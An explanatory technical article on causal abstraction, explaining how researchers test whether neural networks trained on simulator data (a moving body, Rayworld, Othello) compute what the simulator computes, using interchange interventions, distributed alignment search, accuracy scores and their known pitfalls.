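# Testing whether a neural network computes what a known simulator computes

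## The simulator as the reference for what a network computes

The procedure a neural network learns from examples is usually hard to find out, because nobody wrote it down. One line of experiments partly avoids this difficulty by training networks on data from a simulator, a program written by people that generates sequences of observations, such as the moves of a board game or the frames of a video of moving discs. The network learns to predict the next observation. After training, a researcher can change a variable in the simulator, make the matching change inside the network, and compare the results. This comparison is based on causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal description is true of a more detailed system.

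### A simulator written as a causal model

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, describe a simulator as something that holds a state, advances it by a rule and renders it into observations. A simple example is one body moving on a line, whose state is a position x and a velocity v. Each update adds v to x and leaves v unchanged, and the rendering rule prints only the position. Started at x = 2 with v = 3, the program prints 2, 5, 8, 11. A network trained on many such sequences has to predict 11 from 2, 5, 8. Velocity never appears in its data, so it has to compute from the earlier positions something it can use in place of velocity.

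The simulators used in experiments are not much more complicated. In Rayworld, which Brodjian and colleagues built, two discs move at constant velocity in a plane. The state holds eight numbers (two position and two velocity coordinates for each disc), the update rule adds each velocity to its position, and the rendering rule casts a fan of 128 rays from an observer and records the brightness of the disc each ray hits, if any. In their other environment, the board game Othello, the state is the board, the update rule places a token and flips the tokens it encloses, and the observation is the move.

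A simulator of this kind is also a structural causal model. That is a set of variables with one equation for each, which gives the variable's value in terms of other variables, together with some outside inputs that no equation explains. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define an intervention on such a model as replacing a variable's equation with a constant. The simulator fits the definition once every variable gets a separate copy for each time step t. For the body on a line, with o for the observation, the equations are

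xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ,  vₜ₊₁ = vₜ,  oₜ = xₜ.

Each variable affects only later steps, except that the state also affects the observation at the same step. No variable therefore depends on itself, and a single pass through the equations gives every value. Setting the velocity to −1 at step 2 means replacing the equation for v₂ with v₂ = −1. Nothing before that step changes. From x₂ = 8, the body now moves to 7, 6, 5 instead of 11, 14, 17. The outside inputs are the starting values and any random choices the program makes. In the Othello data, for instance, the generator picks each move at random from the legal ones.

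Rubenstein and colleagues treat a general linear version, Xₜ₊₁ = A Xₜ + Eₜ, where X is the whole state, A is a fixed matrix and E is the noise. Their interventions hold a variable fixed at every time step, whereas an experiment on a network usually overwrites it once and then lets the network run. The same causal reading extends to programs unrelated to physics. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply it to Turing machines, where the variables are the cells of the tape and an intervention holds a cell at a chosen symbol. They argue that any computational explanation relies, at least implicitly, on some causal reading of the program.

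### Reading and changing the inside of a network

A trained network is also a chain of equations, though a much longer one. Between input and output it computes lists of numbers called activations, and the list at a given layer and time step is its hidden state. The Rayworld and Othello networks have 512 activations at each layer. These numbers are unlabeled, but a researcher can record all of them and overwrite any of them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is unusual, since nobody can measure and manipulate the small-scale variables of the weather, a brain or an economy with perfect precision.

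The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a simulator variable from the network's hidden state. To train a probe for velocity, a researcher runs the network on many sequences, records the hidden state and true velocity for each, and fits the probe to those pairs. If the probe predicts velocity correctly on new sequences, the hidden state contains information about velocity, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no causal role.

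To learn whether the network uses the information, one has to intervene: overwrite part of the hidden state and let the remaining layers compute from there. The awkward part is choosing which numbers to write. An activation swap, or interchange intervention, takes them from a second run of the same network. Suppose the network has read 2, 5, 8 in one run and 9, 8, 7 in another. The researcher suspects that a certain group of activations carries velocity, and copies that group from the run with velocity −1 into the run with velocity 3. If the suspicion is right, the network should now predict 7, the result of position 8 and velocity −1. A prediction of 11 would mean that the copied activations do not carry velocity, or that the later layers do not take it from there. And a prediction of 6, the next number in the other run, would suggest that the group carries position as well. (Other papers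 call the same operation activation patching.)

### What the simulator provides and what it leaves open

Most research on the internals of neural networks has no such reference. Language models, for example, learn from text that people wrote, and no program lets researchers change a writer's intention and see what the writer would have written instead.

A simulator provides exact labels. For example, it can record a disc's velocity with every frame, so nobody has to estimate it from a video. The simulator also shows the correct outcome of an edit. If researchers change a variable and continue running the program, its output is what the network should produce after the matching change. Researchers can also choose the training data. Brodjian and colleagues kept the network design, training procedure and evaluation the same and varied only the environment, by altering the rules of Othello or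 the number of rays through which the discs appear. When two of their networks differ, the environment is the likely reason.

A simulator can run from any state, including states that never occur in its own data. For example, flipping the color of one token on an Othello board can produce a position that no legal game reaches. The rules still determine which moves are legal there, but training did not require the network to get such positions right, so a failure on one is weaker evidence than a failure on an ordinary position.

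Researchers also used simulators to judge networks' forecasts before anyone used them to check hidden states. *FORCE* (2026), a paper on editing the relations between objects in video models, cites work from 2020 and 2022 that started a forecast from a modified initial condition and scored it against simulated ground truth. Because this kind of edit changes the input, it tests how the network behaves in a changed situation but reveals little about which variables the network works with.

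Matching a simulator's outputs does not show that a network computes them the same way, because many programs give the same outputs. For the body on a line, a second program could store the starting position a, the step size b and a clock t, and print a + b·t. With a = 2 and b = 3 it prints 2, 5, 8, 11, as the simulator does, and the two agree for every starting position and velocity. A probe for velocity would succeed perfectly on the second program, since b is the velocity. But if the velocity is changed to −1 in both programs after the third number, the simulator adds −1 to the current position and prints 8 − 1 = 7, while the second program applies the new b to every step since the start and prints 2 + 3·(−1) = −1.

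Geiger, Harding and Icard give a starker case, in which an inner variable has no effect at all. They compare two circuits that take four bits and output yes if the first two bits are alike and the last two are alike, or if both pairs differ. One circuit computes whether each pair is alike and compares the results. The other also computes whether the first two bits are alike, but computes its output directly from all four bits without using that result. Given 1, 1, 0, 0, both output yes. Forcing "the first two are alike" to false changes the first circuit's output to no, while the second still outputs yes. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term equifinality for the general problem that distinct mechanisms can be indistinguishable from observation alone.

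### Three claims about a network and its simulator

People easily confuse three claims: that a network predicts like the simulator, that it can be driven like the simulator, and that it computes like the simulator. Each claim needs its own evidence.

To test whether a network predicts like the simulator, it is enough to compare their outputs on sequences that were not in the training data, preferably including some from unfamiliar starting conditions. The program with the clock passes any such test. Probes give information about what the hidden state contains, but they do not show how the network reaches its output.

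A network can be driven like the simulator if there is a recipe that turns a desired simulator state into a change to the hidden state, after which the network's output matches the edited simulator's. To test this, one makes edits on new cases, compares the results with the simulator's, and checks that the edits have not damaged the rest of the output. Brodjian and colleagues call this property editability, and they say it concerns how well one can control a model and leaves open whether the model represents or advances its state as a simulator would. The clock program, for example, can be controlled perfectly through position and velocity, although it stores no current position and never updates one by adding a velocity. To put the body at position x with velocity v at time t, one sets b = v and a = x − v·t. For position 8 and velocity −1 at t = 2, this gives a = 10, and the program then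 prints 7, 6, 5, as the edited simulator does.

The claim that a network computes like the simulator is much stronger. It requires an alignment, a map that says which part of the hidden state stands for which simulator variable, and interventions on each aligned part must have the effects that the simulator's equations predict. Matching final outputs is not enough. If the simulator computes the position at step 3 on its way to step 4, the network's version of that position must also respond correctly to interventions. Méloux and colleagues note that even a perfect score on activation swaps does not establish full causal abstraction, because the usual score measures only the outputs. They also want researchers to intervene on the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check whether those parts are irrelevant.

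Their own experiment supports these requirements. They took ten complex systems with agreed causal explanations, altered the systems or the explanations so that the two no longer matched, and checked whether more than thirty measures of explanatory quality could distinguish the matching pairs from the mismatched ones. Only causal measures did so reliably, and only when they included tests of the left-out variables. They had built the correct alignments by hand, so the experiment tested how well the measures judge an existing alignment, not how to find one in a trained network.

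The strength of the claim also depends on which alignments are allowed. If the alignment may multiply the step size by the clock, then a + b·t can count as the clock program's current position and the program matches the simulator, but it doesn't match if each simulator variable has to correspond to a single stored number. A claim that a network computes what its simulator computes is therefore incomplete without a description of the kind of alignment allowed.

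### From causal models to tests against simulators

The theory began with the general question of when two causal models at different levels of detail describe the same system. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrated it in 2017 with cholesterol. Early studies treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got conflicting results, because total cholesterol is the sum of two substances, one that raises the risk and one that lowers it. Two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" is not a well-defined intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues called a good match between models an exact transformation. It requires that intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing first and then making the corresponding intervention in the simple model.

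Beckers and Halpern, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), found that condition too broad because it relates some models that they regarded as significantly different. This happens partly because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide the differences, and partly because one may choose the matching of interventions separately from the matching of states. They proposed a series of stricter definitions and expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful. It sorts the detailed variables into groups and assigns each group to one variable of the simpler model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, then allowed matches that hold only up to some error.

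Geiger, Lu and colleagues brought the theory to neural networks in 2021. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, hypothetically by adding the first two and storing that sum somewhere. The test runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and replaces the suspected sum with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Their main experiment used logic problems in English whose labels come from a known algorithm, and that algorithm served as the reference causal model for the networks they tested. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the problems right and partly reproduced the algorithm's causal structure. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

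By 2026 several groups were running tests of this kind against simulators of games and moving objects. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, change the velocity of one of two colliding objects with a single edit to the hidden state, let the network run on its own for twelve steps, and compare the resulting path with the simulator's. *RolloutFaith* (2026) audits lasting internal interventions in models that predict images. The purpose of the comparison has begun to vary. *Parasite Features* (2026) keeps the older framing, in which the high-level model is an algorithm that the network might implement. Brodjian and colleagues want to drive the network with the simulator, which they describe as "not a hypothesis about its computation".

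## The test: do edits to the network match edits to the simulator?

Comparing an edited network with an edited simulator requires a way to translate between them and a condition that the translated results must meet. Causal abstraction expresses both in one equation.

### The commuting condition

Suppose a researcher overwrites some activations of a network N, and call this edit I. Two maps connect the network with its simulator S. The map τ (tau) turns a complete record of the network's activations into a complete record of the simulator's variables. The map ω (omega) turns an edit to the network into an edit to the simulator. If N[I] stands for everything the network computes with edit I in place, the condition that Geiger and colleagues give in *Causal Abstraction* is

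τ(N[I]) = S[ω(I)]  for every edit I that ω covers.

On the left side of the equation, we edit the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the edit and then run the simulator with it. Editing and translating commute when their order makes no difference. For the body on a line, suppose ω translates a certain overwrite at step 2 as "set v to −1". The network's translated record must then contain the edited simulator's positions, 7, 6, 5, and velocity −1 at each of those steps, because the equation compares complete records, not only printed outputs. Any edit for which the two sides differ is a counterexample.

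The equation alone leaves a lot of freedom in the choice of τ and ω, which was part of Beckers and Halpern's complaint about exact transformations. Constructive abstraction removes much of that freedom by deriving both maps from an alignment, which has one group of activations for each simulator variable and a leftover group that corresponds to no variable. Each group except the leftover one has a function that maps its activations to a value of its variable. Together these functions determine both τ and ω, so ω can't be chosen separately. The map ω covers only edits that overwrite whole groups. It doesn't translate an edit to half of the velocity group, because velocity is a single variable in the simulator. If the equation holds with these maps, the simulator is a constructive abstraction of the network.

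Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment of this kind combines three simplifications: dropping variables, bundling several variables into one, and treating different values as the same. In a layer of 512 activations, a researcher might ignore 500, bundle the other 12 into a position group and a velocity group, and treat every pattern that the velocity group takes when v = 2 as the single value 2.

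### Swapping activations and counting matches

Checking the equation requires network edits whose matching simulator edits are known. Arbitrary numbers written into the velocity group may not correspond to any velocity. An interchange intervention avoids this by copying the group's numbers from another run of the same network. The input of that run is the source, s, and the input of the run that receives the numbers is the base, b. If G is the copied group, the edited run is N[G ← G(s)](b). The matching simulator run is S[V ← V(s)](b), where V is the variable that G is supposed to represent.

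Swaps also supply the functions that the alignment needs. The activations G has on input s stand for the value V has when the simulator runs on s. Geiger and colleagues note that two inputs may produce the same activations in G but different values of V. Then no function maps G's activations to V's values, and the proposed abstraction fails before any swap is made.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree. With n inputs, and every input serving as base and as source,

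IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1{ out N[G ← G(s)](b) = out S[V ← V(s)](b) },

where "out" picks the output and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. A swap can also take different variables from k different sources, in which case the sum runs over nᵏ⁺¹ combinations. If base and source are always the same input, no swap changes anything and IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

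In a small problem, researchers can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for the problem of the two circuits (whether both pairs match or neither does), using shapes instead of bits. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. They used code to confirm that the network matches the obvious algorithm (compare each pair, then compare the results) on every swap the alignment covers. Positions and velocities take far too many values to try every swap, so researchers test a sample, and the score depends on which swaps they draw. If most sources have nearly the same velocity as their bases, a network that ignores the swap will still score well.

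### Searching for the alignment

Trained networks often spread a variable over many activations that also carry other information, whereas so far we have assigned each variable to a particular group of activations. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025), for example, networks read a number of tokens and a trigger, then have to produce the same number of response tokens and an end token. A simple program solves this task with one count that goes up before the trigger and down after it. In one recurrent network with 20 units, two units visibly rose and fell with this count. But copying both units' activations from another sequence produced the behavior the program predicts in only 39.9% of trials.

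*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for variables along directions that mix many activations. One step of the search goes as follows.

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the hidden states h_b and h_s at a chosen layer and time step.
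2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R. Each of the new coordinates is a weighted sum of the original activations.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and leave the rest alone.
4. Multiply by the inverse matrix R⁻¹ to get back to ordinary activations, put the result into the network, and let the later layers compute an output.
5. Make the matching swap in the simulator, measure how far the two outputs are apart, and adjust R slightly to reduce the difference.

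With D for a diagonal matrix that has ones at the swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere, and E for the identity matrix, the second to fourth steps amount to

h′ = R⁻¹[(E − D)·R·h_b + D·R·h_s].

The last step is to train R alone by ordinary gradient descent, with the simulator's edited output as the training signal. The network's weights and the simulator stay fixed, so the search can only find directions along which swaps already work and cannot add a variable that the network lacks.

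Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that had learned the task with two matching pairs. For the algorithm that compares each pair separately, the best rotation gave an IIA of 100%, while the best group of neighboring units they found gave 60%. One weakness is that they measured these scores on the same swaps they used to train the rotation. Grant and colleagues instead trained on 10,000 swaps and measured scores on held-out swaps.

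DAS can also use a second rotation to split a successful subspace into parts. In a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "taxi implies car", and swaps there matched the algorithm perfectly. But the second rotation split the subspace almost completely into one part for each word. The model stored the two words separately, and copying both also copied their relation. In the network with the matching pairs, no such split worked, so that network seems to store the comparison itself.

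DAS still requires choosing k, the number of coordinates to swap. Trying every k for a hidden state with 1,024 activations would in principle take 1,024 runs. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a soft boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates, which training can move and gradually sharpens. They applied this method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, on the task of deciding whether a price lies between two bounds. They compared four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly. The two that check the price against a bound reached the model's own accuracy of 85%. The other two, one based on the midpoint of the range and one that passes on both bounds together, peaked at about 72%.

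A score of 72% is only about 12 points above the random baseline for these two algorithms. They scored about 60% with a random rotation in place of the trained one, because many swaps leave the correct answer unchanged. For the successful pair, the random baseline was about 50%. An IIA should therefore be reported with its baseline and the network's ordinary accuracy, which is usually an upper limit on IIA.

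### Where, when and how close

Testing with a simulator that has a state involves some choices that don't arise for a question with a single answer. The simulator has a separate copy of each variable for every time step, so the researcher has to decide which layer and time step in the network should hold the counterpart of each copy.

Results can depend heavily on the layer searched. In the small network with the matching pairs, the alignment in the first layer scored 100%, but its counterparts scored 57% in the second layer and 50%, which is chance, in the third. By then the network has presumably combined the two comparisons into its answer. Researchers therefore usually search several layers. Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at several positions in the text, plus one position before the price appears, where they expected to find nothing.

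The choice of time step depends on the type of network. A recurrent network passes one hidden state from each step to the next, and everything it retains about the past has to go through that state. A transformer can look back at all earlier positions, so it may not carry a running state at all. In two-layer transformers, Grant and colleagues replaced the latest hidden state after the first layer with one from a different sequence. In about 96% of trials the swap did not change the transformers' behavior, because they recomputed the count from the whole sequence at each step. The architecture partly forces this. Grant and colleagues prove that a state built up step by step needs a new layer for every update, so two layers cannot carry a count through a long sequence. Swapping individual tokens' contributions to the count worked much better, with an IIA of 93.5% in one version of the task.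 So if a swap at a single step fails in a transformer, the variable may still affect the output, although the network does not carry it forward as the simulator does.

The simulator applies the same rule at every step, which is a reason to require a single alignment for all time steps. Grant and colleagues drew the time steps of base and source independently and trained one map for all of them. They counted a trial as correct only if every remaining token with a determined value was right, so one mistake late in a long sequence failed the trial. Fitting a separate map at each step would be easier, but it could also succeed on a network that encodes velocity differently at each step.

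Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, found that the effect of an edit moves into other directions of the network's state. Using the two-object simulator of Liu and Chen, they inserted a velocity change along four fixed directions of a recurrent network's 192-dimensional state. One step later, these directions contained only 0.8–13.7% of the difference between the edited and unedited runs (by squared length, in three trained networks), so a test that checked only those directions would miss most of the edit's effect. When they carried the four directions forward with the network's own dynamics, the resulting directions still captured 86.9–97.4% of the difference. Some drift would occur even with one fixed alignment, since a changed velocity also changes the position from the next step on. The finding therefore doesn't exclude a single map for the whole state, and Chen and Liu leave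 open whether a small self-contained state exists.

IIA is too strict for continuous outputs, because it counts a prediction of 4.0003 as a failure when the edited simulator outputs 4. Almost any network would score close to zero. Geiger and colleagues define a general version in which the researcher chooses a measure of how close the two results are, a probability distribution over edits, and a statistic such as the average. IIA is the special case in which the measure is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise. For moving bodies, the score could be the average distance between predicted and simulated positions, or the largest distance, as in Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's work on approximate abstraction.

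A distance also needs a scale, such as the error without the edit. If the network predicts 5 without an edit and the edited simulator outputs 4, a prediction of 3.5 after the edit removes half of the error. Chen and Liu use a score of this type, which they call recovery. It is 0 if the network continues as if it had not been edited and 1 if it comes as close to the target as a reference edit does. Their target is the network's own forecast after it reads an observation with the changed velocity, rather than the simulator's path. This keeps ordinary forecasting errors out of the score, but a network that models velocity incorrectly could still score well because it is compared with its own forecast.

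Another option is to check whether a model can pick out the right future from a set of candidates. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) does this after setting a state variable in the simulator and regenerating the next observation. This test doesn't require a threshold for how close a prediction must be, but it is easier when the candidates are less similar to each other.

### One simulator and two networks

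A small example shows the effect of these choices. The simulator again predicts the next position of a body on a line as x + v. In the base run, the body was at 1 and is now at 3, so v = 2 and the next position is 5. In the source run, it was at 10 and is now at 11, so v = 1. Swapping the source's velocity into the simulator's base run gives 3 + 1 = 4. A network passes if the same swap makes it output 4 too.

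Network A stores position and velocity in rotated form. Its two activations are a₁ = 0.8x − 0.6v and a₂ = 0.6x + 0.8v, and it predicts 0.2a₁ + 1.4a₂, which equals x + v. The base activations are 1.2 and 3.4, and the source activations are 8.2 and 7.4. Copying only a₁ from the source gives a prediction of 6.4, and copying only a₂ gives 10.6, so neither unit alone stores the velocity. Undoing the rotation gives (x, v) = (3, 2) for the base and (11, 1) for the source. Replacing the base velocity with the source velocity gives (3, 1), rotating back gives activations of 1.8 and 2.6, and the network predicts 4. DAS should find this rotation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar network, which stores two truth values rotated by 20°.

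Network B stores the last two positions, p (previous) and c (current), and predicts 2c − p. It makes the same predictions as A, since c + (c − p) = 2c − p. A probe can also read the velocity from B without error, by computing c − p. The table shows the results of three attempts to swap the velocity. In the last column, each network continues from its own predictions.

| Edit | State after the edit | Next three positions |
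|---|---|---|
| Simulator: swap v | x = 3, v = 1 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Network A: swap after undoing the rotation | x = 3, v = 1 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Network B: swap the unit p | p = 10, c = 3 | −4, −11, −18 |
| Network B: orthogonal swap along the velocity direction | p = 1.5, c = 2.5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 |
| Network B: linear swap that holds c fixed | p = 2, c = 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

Swapping p puts a previous position of 10 next to a current position of 3, which implies a velocity of −7. The orthogonal swap, the kind that DAS performs, changes the state along the direction in which c − p grows fastest and gives the correct new velocity. But it also moves the body back from 3 to 2.5, so every later position is off by half a unit.

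This happens because a rotation reads and changes a coordinate along the same direction, while B needs two different directions. Reading the velocity takes both units, but changing it without moving the body means changing p alone. No other rotation solves the problem for all pairs of inputs. The velocity direction is the only one along which the effect of the swap depends on velocity alone, and there the change in the prediction is always one and a half times what it should be. A general linear change of coordinates, from (p, c) to (c, c − p), can read along one direction and write along another. It turns (1, 3) into (3, 2). Swapping the second number gives (3, 1), which converts back to p = 2 and c = 3.

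So whether B passes depends on which maps the test allows, even though the velocity is perfectly readable from B. The definition of DAS permits any invertible map in principle, but Geiger and colleagues use only rotations, partly because they are easier to compute with. With rotations, the result also depends on an activation's units, which are arbitrary, so it is hard to interpret as a fact about the computation. If B stored c at ten times its present scale and divided the outgoing weight by ten, it would compute the same function in the same way, but the orthogonal swap would give 3.99 instead of 3.5.

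General linear maps avoid this problem, but they are less able to tell programs apart. With such maps, both A and B match a simulator that tracks position and velocity, and both also match a program that tracks the last two positions. Grant and colleagues found the same thing in some recurrent networks trained on a version of the counting task in which the tokens before and after the trigger are identical. With rotations, these networks matched the program with a single count rather poorly. With general linear maps, the match rose above 95% both for that program and for one that keeps a separate count for each of the two phases. The single count is the difference between those two counts, just as the velocity is the difference between two positions. The linear maps did not make every program fit, since one alternative reached only 72.2% and 89.4% in the two types of network tested.

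In the theory of Geiger and colleagues, two models that translate into each other without loss are equivalent descriptions of one causal system. Position and velocity translate without loss into two positions, so one can conclude that nothing distinguishes the two descriptions. Grant and colleagues are more cautious. For the networks that needed a linear map, they conclude only that one can recover separate variables for the count and the phase, change them and get predictable behavior, not that the networks have such variables. That is clearly enough to control the network through its simulator's variables. To claim that the network computes as the simulator does, a researcher would have to justify the class of maps as well as report the score. This justification matters even more with unrestricted non-linear maps, which loosen the test further.

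## What passing or failing the test can show

The test can pass a network that doesn't compute what its simulator computes, and it can fail one that does. False passes are easiest to produce when the alignment is flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment may use any invertible map, every network that meets five conditions passes the swap test for every algorithm that solves its task.

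### A map that makes every swap succeed

The conditions are:

1. The inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
2. At every layer, different inputs lead to different hidden states.
3. At every layer, each possible output is the network's clear first choice for at least one hidden state.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order of layers, with at least one coordinate per layer left over.
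5. The network solves the task on every input.

The proof constructs a map that carries out the algorithm itself. We can return to the body on a line, now with whole-number positions and a network that picks the next position from a list. In the base run, the body is at 3 with velocity 2, and the network predicts 5. In the source run, it is at 11 with velocity 1, and the network predicts 12. The map gives each run a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the run, such as (0.1, 0.1) for the base and (0.2, 0.2) for the source. We call the first coordinate "velocity" and read it with a lookup table that converts 0.1 to 2 and 0.2 to 1.

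Copying the source's velocity into the base gives the code (0.2, 0.1), which no ordinary run produces. The map still has to assign a hidden state to this code, but the definition doesn't restrict which one. Since the simulator outputs 4 after this swap, we can choose any unused hidden state from which the network also outputs 4. The swap then succeeds even if nothing inside the network works like a velocity.

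The full proof repeats this argument layer by layer. A mixed code identifies the base and the source, so it determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. The third condition guarantees that some hidden state produces that output, and because the output wins by a clear margin, uncountably many states do. Countably many inputs produce only countably many codes, so there is always an unused state for the map to assign.

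Sutter and colleagues defend the second condition by proving that transformers almost surely meet it before training, if one ignores rounding. But a network trained on a simulator might violate it. If its hidden state kept only the current Othello board, two move orders that lead to the same board would produce the same hidden state. An algorithm with a variable for move order would then fail the test under every map.

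### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training on a limited number of swaps can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: groups of individual activations, rotations as in DAS, and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear but easy to invert. They scored them all on held-out swaps.

They first trained a small network with three layers of 16 units on the task with two matching pairs, reaching more than 99% accuracy. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. IIA was close to perfect in every layer with the non-linear map, so the apparent finding that the comparisons are in the early layers depended on the kind of map. When they applied their most complex map to the same network with its random starting weights, IIA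 was still more than 80%.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes, saved at many stages of training. Given text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but the non-linear map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of all sizes. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, whereas an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including the start.

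An untrained network does not solve the task, so it fails the theorem's fifth condition, and these results go beyond what the theorem guarantees. The maps also worked on swaps that were not used in training, so memorization does not easily explain the results. But IIA was low after a larger change, when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and a different set for testing.

### Which maps to allow

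One reply is to restrict the alignment to linear maps, for which the theorem does not hold. The Pythia results give this some support, because the IIA of the rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say they find this suggestive but cannot turn it into an argument. But in some cases the rotations scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

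A linear restriction can also miss variables that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. In their account of computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues count multidimensional features as linear, and they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. They accept a non-linear case in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, where a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the position in the sequence. This exception matters here because many networks trained on simulators are also small and recurrent.

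Another option is to report how complex a map must be for the test to succeed. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, one- and two-layer maps failed early in training but eventually reached perfect IIA. This seems to reflect a real change in the model during training. But nobody has established how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same dispute about probes, because a powerful probe can compute the variable it is supposed to find. They proposed several measures, such as testing how well a probe memorizes arbitrary labels, but none settled the dispute. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss part of the computation, while unrestricted maps match everything, and there is no principled stopping point in between.

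Geiger and colleagues instead define implementation relative to a class of permitted changes of variables. They are inclined to accept any class, including the unrestricted one, because a successful alignment gives control over the network. It identifies edits to the network that have the effects the algorithm predicts and that can be made independently of each other. On this reading, the proof of Sutter and colleagues shows how to control a network through any algorithm that solves its task.

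Their two four-bit circuits show how permissive this definition is. Both circuits compare the first pair of bits, but only one uses the result. If we change variables and call the last two bits "alike" whenever the unused result agrees with the output, the circuit that ignores the comparison turns into the one that uses it. The edit that makes the first pair "not alike" then has to overwrite the unused result and replace the rule for the output with one that depends only on the last two bits. By their definition, the circuit that ignores the comparison still implements the algorithm of the circuit that uses it.

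Geiger and colleagues grant that many people would deny this, and they attribute the disagreement to different views of what makes a good explanation. Suppose a child has learned the task with pairs of shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. An alignment is explanatory if it supports such predictions, and one built from parts unrelated to how the system works probably won't. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear alignments helped predict how a language model handles the price task when the prices are in an unfamiliar currency.

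Saying that a network trained on a simulator implements it in this permissive sense is close to saying that one can control the network through the simulator's variables. Showing that the network computes as the simulator does requires more evidence, and the failure on new names suggests a practical check. Researchers can fit the alignment on some speeds, board positions or numbers of steps and test it on others. A lookup table would fail this test because it has no entries for new cases. But passing the test doesn't establish the mechanism, because a simple map can generalize well and still work through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

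### A swap that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and colleagues described this problem in 2023 as an interpretability illusion for edits to a subspace. A small network shows how it arises, even though the map is only a rotation. Suppose a layer has three activations. The first, h₁, equals the velocity, but no later layer reads it. The second, h₂, is zero on every input, although the next layer would read it if it changed. The third, h₃, also equals the velocity, and the next layer uses it. With position x supplied separately, the network predicts

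x + 2h₂ + h₃.

On ordinary inputs this equals x + v. The base again has position 3 and velocity 2, and the source has velocity 1, so the correct prediction after the swap is 4.

| Swap | h₁, h₂, h₃ after the swap | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0, 2 | 5 |
| h₁ alone | 1, 0, 2 | 5 |
| h₂ alone | 2, 0, 2 | 5 |
| Halfway direction between h₁ and h₂ | 1.5, −0.5, 2 | 4 |
| h₃ alone | 2, 0, 1 | 4 |
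| Ordinary run with position 3 and velocity 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 4 |

Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the prediction. But swapping along the direction halfway between them takes the difference in velocity from h₁ and adds half of it to h₂, which the next layer doubles. The prediction is then x + v + 2·(v′ − v)/2 = x + v′, where v′ is the source's velocity, so the swap gives the correct result for every pair of inputs. DAS could find this direction as easily as h₃, because both have an IIA of 100%. Swapping along this direction doesn't change h₃, though, which is the activation that normally carries the velocity to the output.

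According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating an edit, and that they depend on the definition of causality. The example makes the second point plausible. The halfway direction is a cause if a cause is anything that reliably changes the prediction when one sets it, and someone who wants to control the network can use it. But a claim about how the network computes needs a cause that makes a difference in the network's ordinary runs, and the halfway direction doesn't, because h₂ is always zero in those runs.

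### States the network never visits

The faulty swap in the table gives h₂ a value of −0.5, which no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that swaps often create such states. Suppose the hidden states of a class fill a disc of radius r centered at the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center and so outside the disc. They prove that, with enough pairs, this happens for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

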